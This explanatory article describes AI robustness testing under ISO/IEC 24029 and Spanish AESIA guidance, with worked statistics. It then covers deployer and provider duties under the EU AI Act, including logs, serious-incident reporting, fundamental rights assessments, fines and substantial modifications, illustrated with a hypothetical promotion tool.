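Global robustness covers all valid inputs. AESIA notes that it is harder to specify because the provider has to define a valid range for each input feature. This is easy for a feature such as years of service but hard for a single pixel, which has no meaning by itself.

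A global property also can't just be local stability at every point. Someone could change 5% of the words in a true complaint, then another 5%, and so on until it became a false one. If no small step may change the label, both complaints must get the same label. Useful global properties therefore have to be more modest, such as a rule that raising an employee's appraisal grade never lowers the promotion score.

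AESIA asks providers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global robustness. Local tests find weak spots, often near the boundary between two outputs. Global checks give guarantees over the expected range of inputs.

### Proof, sampling and trying it out

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 is a technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, and the draft of Part 3 covers statistical ones.

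A formal method uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for a whole set of inputs. Suppose a simple promotion tool calculates its score as twice the appraisal grade plus years in the post, and proposes promotion at 12 or above. An employee with a grade of 4.5 and four years in the post scores 13. If the grade could be wrong by up to 0.2 and the years by up to 0.5, the score must lie between 12.1 and 13.9. This proves, without testing individual errors, that no error within those limits can change the proposal.

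Abstract interpretation, a formal technique for neural networks, carries ranges like these through the network's layers. The computed ranges tend to become wider than the true ones, so the method may fail to prove a property that holds. The ISO/IEC draft describes such methods as sound but possibly incomplete, meaning that any property they prove is true but they may not prove every true property. AESIA also mentions that these methods are difficult to scale.

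AESIA's example of a formal method fits the term only loosely, because it compares the system with a second, simpler model. The provider of a false-report detector builds a function from word frequencies that gives the correct answer for every complaint in a control group. It then compares the detector's predictions with the function's, both inside and outside the group. Nothing guarantees that the function is right outside the control group, so a disagreement there shows only that one of the two is wrong.

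With statistical methods, testers run the system on a sample of inputs and estimate how often it fails. This proves nothing about untested inputs, but it works on systems too large for formal proof and can cover a much wider range of conditions. The ISO/IEC draft offers two main approaches. In one, the tester measures performance under normal and difficult conditions and calculates the drop. In the other, the tester makes a specific change to the input, such as swapping neighbouring letters, and counts how often the system responds wrongly to it.

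The second approach can work without known correct answers, because it compares the system's outputs with each other. It works best with minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. For the promotion tool, a minimal pair might be the same personnel file with and without a year of parental leave.

The draft also includes methods that need more caution. It allows a tester to treat low uncertainty in a model's predictions as a sign of robustness, but a model can be wrong even when its predictions have low uncertainty. Two other methods estimate how large a disturbance the model can withstand and how sharply its output space curves. The draft allows these only for comparing models, and neither can show by itself that a model is robust enough.

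Empirical methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement. The software firm could run the promotion tool alongside an employer's ordinary promotion round and ask experienced managers to examine cases where the results differ. This might reveal that one department records part-time work unusually, which no one had thought to simulate. But one employer's promotion round is a small sample, so the findings may not apply elsewhere.

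### Testing the false-report detector

AESIA describes a statistical test for the false-report detector in more detail. Small differences in wording should not change the detector's decision, and the worst mistake is to label a true complaint false, because it may then not receive proper attention. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false complaints and makes new versions of each by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a broad list of Spanish words. The tester then compares the results with those for the originals.

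AESIA calls this a sensitivity test, but by the ISO/IEC definition it is a stability test if the tester checks only whether the label changes. Checking the score behind the label makes it a sensitivity test, which can show complaints moving towards the boundary before any cross it.

The guide reports no results, so these figures are invented. The tester takes 100 true complaints, all of which the detector labels correctly, and makes 20 variants of each. The detector labels 48 of the 2,000 variants as false. The flip rate is therefore 2.4%, above the 2% limit the provider had set.

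The detector fails. The ISO/IEC draft requires the tester to set the threshold for the failure rate before the assessment, and in this kind of test the system counts as robust only if the measured rate is below that threshold.

A different sample of variants would have produced a somewhat different number, however. If all 2,000 results were independent, the standard error would be

**√(0.024 × 0.976 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0034**, or 0.34 percentage points.

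An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.7% to 3.1%. If many testers repeated the whole exercise, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. This interval includes the 2% limit, so the test has not established whether the true rate is above or below it. The provider has to show compliance, and this result is not enough to do so.

Even this interval is too narrow, because 20 variants of one complaint are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. If the detector only just accepted the original, many of its variants will flip, while a complaint far from the boundary may produce no flips at all. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

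**1 + (m − 1)ρ**

Here m is the number of variants per complaint, and ρ measures how alike the results within one complaint are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different complaints) to 1 (always the same). With 20 variants and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 2,000 variants carry about as much information as 417 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √4.8, and the interval widens to between 0.9% and 3.9%.

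The tester can estimate ρ from the results. If all 48 flips came from six complaints, eight from each, ρ would be about 0.36 and the interval would run roughly from 0.5% to 4.3%. The engineers could also investigate what those six complaints have in common, such as whether all six people wrote very short statements.

More variants are easy to produce but don't help much. With ρ at 0.2, raising the number of variants per complaint from 20 to 200 increases the equivalent number of independent tests only from 417 to 490. Doubling the number of complaints to 200, with 20 variants each, raises it to 833. A report of 20,000 tests may therefore contain less evidence than one of 4,000, so a reader needs to know how many original complaints there were.

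Whether a system passes also depends on how the tester treats uncertainty. If the tester compares only the measured rate with the limit, the detector passes with 39 flips out of 2,000. If the upper end of the interval must be below 2%, and ρ is still 0.2, it passes only with about 20 or fewer. The ISO/IEC draft uses the simple comparison in its rule for direct tests. Passing the stricter rule would be better evidence for a high-risk system, but the rule makes testing more expensive and will sometimes fail a system that is good enough.

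### What does a clean result prove?

If the detector had produced no flips, the standard error formula would give zero, wrongly suggesting that the test had proved the detector perfectly robust.

The "rule of three" gives a better answer. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After n such tests with no failures, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

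Showing that the failure rate is below a limit of 2% takes about 150 independent tests with no failures. With 100 complaints and one variant of each, even a test with no failures only shows that the rate is below about 3%, so it could not demonstrate compliance. If the tester used 2,000 variants of the same 100 complaints and counted them as independent, the bound would appear to be 0.15%, but it would still be 3% if all the variants of a complaint always behaved alike.

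The rule applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Testing random word changes reveals little about how the model will handle an opponent who chooses the words. An opponent who can submit hundreds of versions and watch the results will find the rare change that works, even if random changes almost never flip the model's output. To test adversarial robustness under the ISO/IEC draft, testers use methods that search for damaging changes up to a fixed size, then measure how many inputs the model misclassifies.

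### Does the test cover the system that will run?

Test results can also stop applying if the provider ships a slightly different version of the system from the one it tested. Engineers often reduce the numerical precision of a neural network to make it run faster, or compile it for another chip. These changes can alter results that lie close to a boundary. The ISO/IEC draft recommends statistical tests after such a change, to check that the system still meets its thresholds.

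AESIA wants the validation and production environments to be identical, or to have mechanisms that can make them identical. In one version of its promotion example, the employer installs the software on its own machines, so the provider can't test on the same hardware. Instead, the provider tests each release against minimum specifications and includes them in the instructions. The tool also records how long each evaluation takes, because an employee could lose a place in the ranking if a score arrives late.

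The draft requires regular tests after a system's release, using data representative of current use and the thresholds from the original validation. Riskier systems must be tested more often. A passing result does not prove that the software is unchanged, since an altered model may perform just as well on the sample.

### What should stay steady, and against what?

The 2.4% in the detector example is how often labels flip when someone randomly replaces 5% of the words in a complaint. Real complainants instead leave out details, use regional expressions, write in a second language or tell the story in the wrong order. A narrower confidence interval around the 2.4% would not show how often labels flip in those cases.

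Tamponi and colleagues distinguish "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". They argue that the use case, the data and the model should guide a provider's choice of disturbances and tests.

The use case affects which errors matter. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, it is better to leave out some harmless videos than to let a harmful one through, so precision (the share of selected videos that are safe) matters most. The operator of a system that detects shoplifters might accept more false alarms to catch most of the thieves. The use case also affects which threats matter. Adversarial attacks are a serious concern for self-driving cars but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

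The form a disturbance takes depends on the data. Pictures may be affected by blur or bad weather, and text may contain a wrong letter, an unusual word or a change in style. The model's design can also affect robustness. For example, batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales values inside a network, can improve accuracy while making some models more vulnerable to attack.

In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about accuracy, using the example of an app said to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in every thousand have melanoma, an app that always answers "no" is also 99.8% accurate. They identify four choices behind any such figure, each involving a judgement about whose mistakes matter and how much: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure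 them on, and where to set the threshold.

These choices affect robustness figures in the same way. Suppose the tester also makes 2,000 variants of false complaints, and only eight of them flip. The combined flip rate is 56 out of 4,000, or 1.4%, so the detector now passes its 2% limit. It handles true complaints no better than before, and the rate is lower only because the provider has averaged the mistake that matters most with one that matters less.

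Someone also has to choose the 2%, because statistics don't determine how many genuine complaints it is acceptable to reject because of their wording. The people who wrote those complaints might prefer a different number from the provider's.

### How much can a general standard settle?

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that horizontal standards, which apply to every sector, can give providers enough guidance. They describe Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 as highly generic, and they expected Part 3 not to solve the problem by itself. They also object that the series covers only neural networks, although many high-risk systems use other techniques.

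The draft of Part 3, dated a month after their paper, partly supports them. It contains methods and examples, but it lets the organisation running the test choose the disturbances and thresholds. It does require that organisation to define the system's domain of use, specify which atypical conditions it is testing, and justify its thresholds in writing. A provider that follows the draft therefore has to state for itself the "of what" and "to what" of robustness.

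Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly predict that the European standard on accuracy and robustness will mostly support procedural compliance, leaving the difficult choices to providers and eventually to enforcement agencies. Standards committees usually avoid hard questions of value, and researchers do not agree on acceptable error rates for different fields. Two technical reports under way, on computer vision and on language tasks, are more specific about the task but unlikely to settle these questions.

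Horizontal standards are still a sensible place to start, because committees could hardly write one for every kind of product by December 2027. The European committee on AI already has 35 standards under development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. If every standard were specific to a sector, a firm with an unusual product would have none to follow. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's combination of general legal requirements and technical standards has worked in many traditional product sectors, though they think AI is harder.

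Many of the problems that can arise in the detector test are not specific to complaints. A horizontal standard could require providers to report the number of independent cases, give an uncertainty interval that allows for clustering, keep back data for a final test and disclose earlier failures. These rules would work equally well for promotion tools and medical scanners. They would also help notified bodies and authorities recognise weak evidence.

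A horizontal standard can't list the disturbances that matter in a particular trade, but specialists would think of them, such as parental leave in personnel records or a different make of scanner in radiology. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose several layers: horizontal standards for shared principles and terms, domain-specific standards for risks and suitable methods, and a repository of benchmarks and practices that providers can add to. The repository could keep up with new techniques better than a printed standard, but it would need an independent editor because providers have a reason to contribute tests their own products pass.

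The European committee once planned something closer to this. An earlier abstract for Part 2 on DIN's site described horizontal requirements and a method for adapting them to specific domains and applications. The newer abstract does not mention that method. Neither does the Part 4 abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which describes requirements and guidance for accuracy that are "not specific to any particular sector". The method may still be in the full text, since an abstract is a poor guide to a draft. If it isn't, the software firm will have to identify problems specific to its own application without that help, such as appraisals that are missing because people took parental leave.

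## What a deployer must do and record under the EU AI Act

Most duties of the employer that buys the promotion tool refer to the tool's instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the circumstances that could affect them.

The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures, the hardware and maintenance the tool needs (including software updates), and any changes the provider had already planned when it assessed the tool. Where relevant, they must explain how to collect, store and interpret the tool's logs. The provider must include performance figures for particular groups of people, or specifications for the input data, only "when appropriate".

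That qualification leaves a gap. The firm that tested its tool by deleting one appraisal at random could truthfully report that 97% of candidates moved by no more than three places. If the firm did not think it appropriate to give a separate figure for people back from leave, the employer could easily assume that the 97% figure also applies to them.

### The duties in Article 26

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 26* begins with the deployer's duty to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. If the instructions require a manager to review every file with two missing appraisals, the employer needs a procedure to ensure that this happens.

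The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to overlook. A junior personnel officer who can see that a ranking is wrong but can't halt the promotion round doesn't have enough. The employer needs more than an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists a named reviewer with the power to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

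The 2026 amendment softened a separate duty on staff training. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, employers and providers now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The people who oversee a high-risk system must still be competent to do so.

If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose. An employer that supplies the personnel files controls at least the data it sends, but it may have less control over how the tool then combines or converts them.

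The employer must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. It has stronger duties in two situations:

- If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.
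- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

The employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the tool. It must also tell people when a system like this one makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Besides providing transparency, these notices help with monitoring, because an employee who doesn't know about the tool is unlikely to report that it has misread a file. The Act, in Osborne Clarke's edition, allows member states to keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, so a works council may have further rights under national law.

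The Commission must write guidelines on Article 26, which the amendment added to the list in *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 96 sets no deadline for these guidelines.

### What is in the logs, and who keeps them?

Article 12 requires the provider to build a system that can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support both the provider's post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring.

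The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a station, so the provider of the promotion tool decides what each entry contains. A useful entry might include the time, the personnel file's reference number, the values the tool read from the file, the score, any warnings and the software version. Article 12 does not mention the version, but recording it would be an easy way to link each score to a particular release. It would still be weak evidence of runtime integrity, since altered software could record the original version number.

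Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An employer that deploys the software on its own machines will probably control the logs, but it may hold none if the provider runs the software.

The six-month minimum is short for a tool that an employer uses once a year. An employee who learns in November why a colleague won promotion in April could find that the relevant log entries no longer exist. The employer also needs last year's entries to notice unusual rankings this year. A retention period that suits the tool's intended purpose therefore seems to be longer than the minimum, perhaps two promotion rounds. However, data protection law limits how long an employer may keep personal data,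 and the employer should record its reasons for the period it chooses.

Logs are also of little use if no one can find them. IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Following one fault

Suppose in April 2028 the employer updates its personnel system. The old version exported a missing appraisal as a blank, but the new one exports it as a zero. The promotion tool is designed for grades from 1 to 5 and treats the zero as a very poor appraisal. People who missed an appraisal because they were on parental leave drop down the ranking.

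The fault first shows up in the log. If the software firm designed the tool to flag impossible grades, each affected score has a warning beside it. Otherwise the log shows only a few zeros among the grades, and someone has to know that a zero is impossible. A personnel officer notices that a highly regarded engineer has fallen 200 places since the previous round, looks up her entry and finds the zero.

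If the employer has not yet promoted anyone, it has found a risk, and it should stop using the tool and inform the software firm and the authority. Read literally, however, the duty to suspend applies only if the risk comes from using the tool according to its instructions. If the instructions warned against sending grades outside the scale, the employer could argue that this duty does not apply, but it would then be admitting that it had not followed the instructions, which itself breaches Article 26.

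The employer's position changes if it has already used the faulty ranking to promote people. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Passing people over because they took parental leave may well fall into the last category.

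The European Commission published draft guidance on incident reporting in late September 2025, nearly two months after the Act's deadline. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the draft generally treats an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. The zeros certainly caused such a deviation. Whether the incident was serious depends on whether it led to unlawful discrimination. A court could take years to decide that, but the employer and the software firm have to make a judgement within days.

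The employer alerts the software firm first. If it can't reach the firm, the employer has to follow the reporting rules that normally apply to the firm as the provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, another law firm's commentary, explains that a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours.

The software firm must then report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it has established that the tool caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than the deadlines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*:

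| What happened | Latest date for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident, general rule | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (roughly, one that harms people in several member states) | 2 days |

The engineer's case falls under the 15-day rule. If the same fault affected employers in several countries, the two-day rule might apply instead. The firm may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. For some systems, other EU laws already require equivalent incident reports. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that providers of those systems would use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights.

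The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, but the article does not specify when the deployer's knowledge counts. If it counts here, an employer that spends ten days discussing the problem internally leaves the software firm only five. The employer should therefore record when the officer found the zero and when it told the firm.

After reporting the incident, the software firm must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A firm that updates its product every few weeks will need to preserve the faulty version, because the next release might replace it. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. Because the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority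 must also inform the national bodies that protect them.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring throughout a system's lifetime, so monitoring continues during the investigation. The firm would check whether other customers' systems have exported zeros, change the tool to reject grades outside the scale, and add the case to its tests. The employer would correct the export and rank everyone again.

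The employer contributed to this fault by sending bad data, and the software firm by selling a tool that accepted an impossible grade, although Article 15 requires resilience to errors. Neither company has to settle who is to blame before reporting it. Corrective action under Article 73 applies to the system, so the engineer would have to rely mainly on employment law to challenge the decision about her promotion.

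The two halves of this procedure may start to apply on different dates. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 for Article 73, but its page on Article 26 lists 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the promotion tool. The earlier date probably matters little, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the main rules for those have not started to apply.

### Who has which record?

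By the end of the case, the evidence is spread across two companies and at least one authority.

| Record | Who produces it | Who holds it | Minimum period in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Provider | Deployer, with the provider's copy in its technical documentation | Ten years for the provider's copy |
| Automatic logs | The system | Whichever company controls them | Six months |
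| Record of oversight and intervention | Deployer | Deployer | None |
| Alert about a risk or incident | Deployer | Deployer, provider and authority | None |
| Post-market monitoring plan | Provider | Provider | Ten years |
| Data from post-market monitoring | Provider, partly from deployers | Provider | None |
| Serious-incident report | Provider | Provider and authority | None |

The employer's record of what its reviewer saw and did is the least regulated item. Article 26 requires human oversight but does not expressly require a record of each intervention. That record may be the only evidence that anyone was watching the tool, so an employer that keeps none will struggle to prove that it complied.

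The provider and the employer may also answer to different authorities. If the same corporate group makes both the promotion tool and the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally supervises the provider under the amended Act. An employer outside that group remains under its national authority. Different investigators could then hold the provider's file and the employer's logs, and they would have to combine them.

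### Which deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights?

Some deployers also have to assess, before using a system, how that use could affect people's fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services when they use a system from Annex III, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

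An ordinary private employer therefore does not need this assessment for the promotion tool, but a city council does. On a literal reading, a private company that runs a public hospital also needs one, even if it uses the tool only on its own staff.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, presents a questionnaire that these deployers will have to use once it is final. It follows the structure of Article 27(1), which requires the deployer to describe:

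1. the process in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information the provider supplied under Article 13;
5. how it will carry out human oversight;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

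The draft comes with an explanatory notice on who must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the template on their own systems. The duty to do the assessment applies from 2 December 2027.

Only the fourth item refers to the provider's robustness evidence. If a council reads in the instructions that rankings become unreliable when two appraisals are missing, it should consider which of its staff are missing two appraisals. It does not have to test the tool on their files. The assessment could easily miss this weakness if the instructions leave it out.

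The deployer must complete the assessment before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, or on one carried out by the provider. It must update the information if it considers that any of the six items has changed. A new software release is not one of those items, although it could change the risks.

### Which of AESIA's expectations are law?

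AESIA's robustness guide with the promotion example, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), sets out considerably more for deployers to do than the Act requires. It often uses "must", but it has no legal force. It was written before the 2026 amendment, and AESIA planned to revise it afterwards.

| What AESIA expects of the deployer | Nearest text in the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|
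| View and interpret dashboards of all the robustness metrics | Monitor on the basis of the instructions | Advice, unless the instructions require it |
| Have enough training to detect when the system degrades | Assign oversight to competent, trained people | Competence is law; this test of it is advice |
| Use the provider's channels to report errors | Inform the provider where relevant, and always of risks and serious incidents | Reporting is law in those cases; the channel is advice |
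| Be familiar with statistics comparing the system with other current models | None | Advice |
| Study past cases and lessons that the provider has documented | None | Advice |
| Have staff who can apply the provider's plans for safe failure | Competent oversight; suspension when there is a risk | Partly law |

The comparison with other models is the least realistic of these. Few employers could interpret such statistics, and knowing that a rival product scored better would not help a personnel officer decide whether today's ranking is wrong. The dashboards are a better idea, since a chart of incoming grades would have revealed the fault with the zeros on the first day.

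AESIA's advice can become a legal duty when the provider includes it in the instructions for use. If the software firm tells customers to check the dashboard every week, an employer that never opens it is not using the tool according to its instructions. The provider therefore sets some of the deployer's legal obligations. This is sensible because the provider knows which measurements are useful. But it also lets a cautious firm protect itself by listing far more checks than any personnel department will perform.

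AESIA partly counters this in its guide by asking the provider to supply usable tools for observing and reporting degradation, and to help distinguish a customer's misuse from a fault in the system or a wrong assumption about the customer's needs. An employer could ask for both in the contract even though the Act does not list them.

### Who pays the larger fine?

Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to providers that breach their main obligations. Any company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request faces a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, each maximum is the lower of its two amounts.

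The formula can expose the deployer to a much larger fine than the provider. A software firm with 100 employees and a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000 for breaching its obligations as a provider. A customer with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for breaching Article 26, although the software firm has most of the duties and nearly all of the technical evidence.

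These are maximums. Authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional or negligent, and how responsible the company was given the measures it had taken. An employer that can show a named reviewer, working logs and a prompt alert should be in a much better position than one that can't.

The Act provides weaker enforcement for the fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) than for the deployer duties in Article 26. As adopted in 2024, it lists Article 26, but not Article 27, among the provisions that carry the €15 million maximum fine. Penalties for skipping the assessment therefore depend on national rules. Member states also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, which are the main group required to do the assessment.

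### Can a deployer monitor what it cannot measure?

An employer can reasonably object that the Act makes it responsible for monitoring something it can't measure, since it has neither the model's weights nor the original test data.

Article 26 partly answers this objection. It requires the employer to monitor the tool's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions, which is a narrower task than proving that the tool is still as robust as the provider declared. But the duty is weak if the instructions are vague. An employer told only to "watch for unusual results" can comply without learning much.

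The usual reply is that only the deployer sees the local inputs and the local harm, which is convincing for faults like the zeros. The software firm may never see the employer's files, and it cannot know that the engineer is highly regarded. If the provider's interface allows it, an employer can also run simple tests without access to the weights, such as scoring the same file with and without a year of leave.

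The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, makes some of these checks easier. Detecting bias can require sensitive data, such as health records that explain a long absence. The amendment gives deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. Deployers may rely on it only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards as providers.

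The reply is less convincing for harm that shows up only in statistics. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees promotes 50 of them, but none of the 60 who recently took parental leave. If leave made no difference, the chance of this would be about 4%, so the employer should investigate. In a company with 100 employees, where six took leave and five are promoted, the chance that none of the six is promoted is about 73% even if the tool treats them fairly, so a conscientious personnel officer would see nothing unusual.

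The software firm could see it by combining the results of many customers, which no single customer could do. If 20 companies of this smaller size each had six employees back from leave and promoted none of them, the chance of that happening if leave had no effect would be about 0.2%. This calculation treats the companies as independent and assumes that leave-takers are otherwise similar to their colleagues, so the result would justify an investigation but would not prove discrimination.

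The firm can do this only if its customers send it their results, including those that look normal. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Apart from risks and serious incidents, Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant". Neither article clearly requires a small employer to report that it promoted five people and noticed nothing wrong. A provider that wants this evidence should ask for it in the contract, and will need a lawful way to receive the personal data.

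## When a change turns a deployer into a provider

So far, the employer has used the promotion tool as the software firm delivered it. But many customers change their software's settings, train it on their own records, connect it to other systems or find new uses for it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, some of these changes make the customer the provider, and it must then produce the evidence it previously relied on the software firm to provide.

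### Three ways to become the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
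- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding can make a company a provider even though it involves no technical change. If a payroll company sells the promotion tool under its own name, the original test results still apply to the software, and the company's main problem is obtaining them. Read literally, the rule might even cover an employer that puts its logo on the tool's login page. The companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract, but it is unclear from the article whether an authority has to accept their arrangement.

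A change of purpose need not alter the software either. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by a Brussels think tank, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it to filter job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although the underlying model has not changed. CERRE finds it much less clear whether a company becomes a provider when its HR staff rank candidates by hand but use its general assistant to summarise or compare CVs. If that use were enough, many ordinary employers would become providers.

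The seller's marketing also affects whether a customer becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its seller presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the seller's examples promote those uses. The seller of such a system would already be the provider of a high-risk system, so a customer that used it to screen applicants would not have made it high-risk. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding.

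### What the original provider must hand over

Once one of these changes occurs, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, although it remains responsible for the copies it has sold to others. It must cooperate closely with the new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies that, where relevant, this includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
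- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The second item could save the new provider a lot of work. If the software firm knows that its tool misreads files with two missing appraisals, it has to tell the new provider. The first and third are more likely to cause disputes, because the original provider can still protect its trade secrets and intellectual property.

The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The maker of a general chat assistant can use this exemption, but the maker of the promotion tool probably can't, since its product is already high-risk. CERRE wants the Commission to clarify where such a restriction must appear and whether the maker has to enforce it with technical safeguards.

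CERRE also points out that the Act does not appear to require the company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The software firm might therefore never learn that it is no longer the provider of one customer's copy, and could keep counting that customer's results in its own monitoring.

### What is a substantial modification?

The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* has three conditions, and a change must meet all of them:

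1. It happens after the system has gone on sale or into use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The definition does not specify how large the effect on compliance must be, or whether it has to be harmful. For example, a retrained promotion tool might miss fewer deserving candidates overall but more among people back from leave. The retraining arguably affects the tool's compliance even though it improves average performance.

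The European Commission's *Recital 128* sets a lower threshold, since a change only has to be one that "may affect" compliance. Its examples are a new operating system or software architecture. A company usually has to test the changed system to find out whether compliance is affected, so it needs some robustness evidence even to show that it doesn't need a new assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer remains the only user. The company may not have to repeat every test. CERRE cites the Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 handbook on EU product rules, which lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

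### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must have determined the changes and their effect on performance at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The second condition of the definition has a similar effect for a tool whose model stays fixed between releases, because a change the provider planned is not a substantial modification.

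For example, the software firm could plan to retrain its tool every quarter on new appraisals of the same kind. It would release a new version only if it found at least 78% of deserving candidates and passed the test with missing appraisals. An inspector could check each release against those conditions, but a plan to "improve the model from time to time" would be too vague to check against.

CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment requires more testing at the start but leaves room for later changes, including changes by customers. The provider of a promotion tool makes this choice with little outside control because it assesses its own product. In the United States, by contrast, the medical device regulator reviews plans for such changes before a device goes on sale.

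### Five changes to the promotion tool

#### A new threshold

The employer uses the software firm's settings page to lower the score needed for a promotion proposal from 80 to 70. CERRE discusses a similar case and notes that the risks can shift without any change to the code or training data.

Changing the threshold can considerably change how many people a missing appraisal could affect. Suppose a missing appraisal can move a score by up to two points, and 30 of the company's 1,000 employees score within two points of 80. With the threshold at 80, a missing appraisal could change the proposal for at most 30 people. If 90 employees score within two points of 70, lowering the threshold to 70 raises that maximum to 90.

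If the software firm tested thresholds from 60 to 90, it foresaw this change and keeps the provider's duties. If it tested only 80 but let the employer adjust the setting, it is unsettled whether the employer becomes the provider. The employer could reasonably argue that a provider foresees the use of a control it built, and an authority could reply that the firm never assessed the result of the change.

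#### Fine-tuning on company data

Here the employer trains the tool further on ten years of its own promotion decisions. This could teach it the company's past prejudices along with its preferences. CERRE lists fine-tuning on different data among the changes that may affect compliance, and gives the example of retraining that changes accuracy for particular groups. The employer probably becomes the provider unless the software firm planned for customers to retrain the tool this way. CERRE leaves open the harder case of routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind.

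If the tool contains a general-purpose model, a separate test determines whether the employer has also become the provider of that model. The European Commission considers whoever modifies a model to be its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

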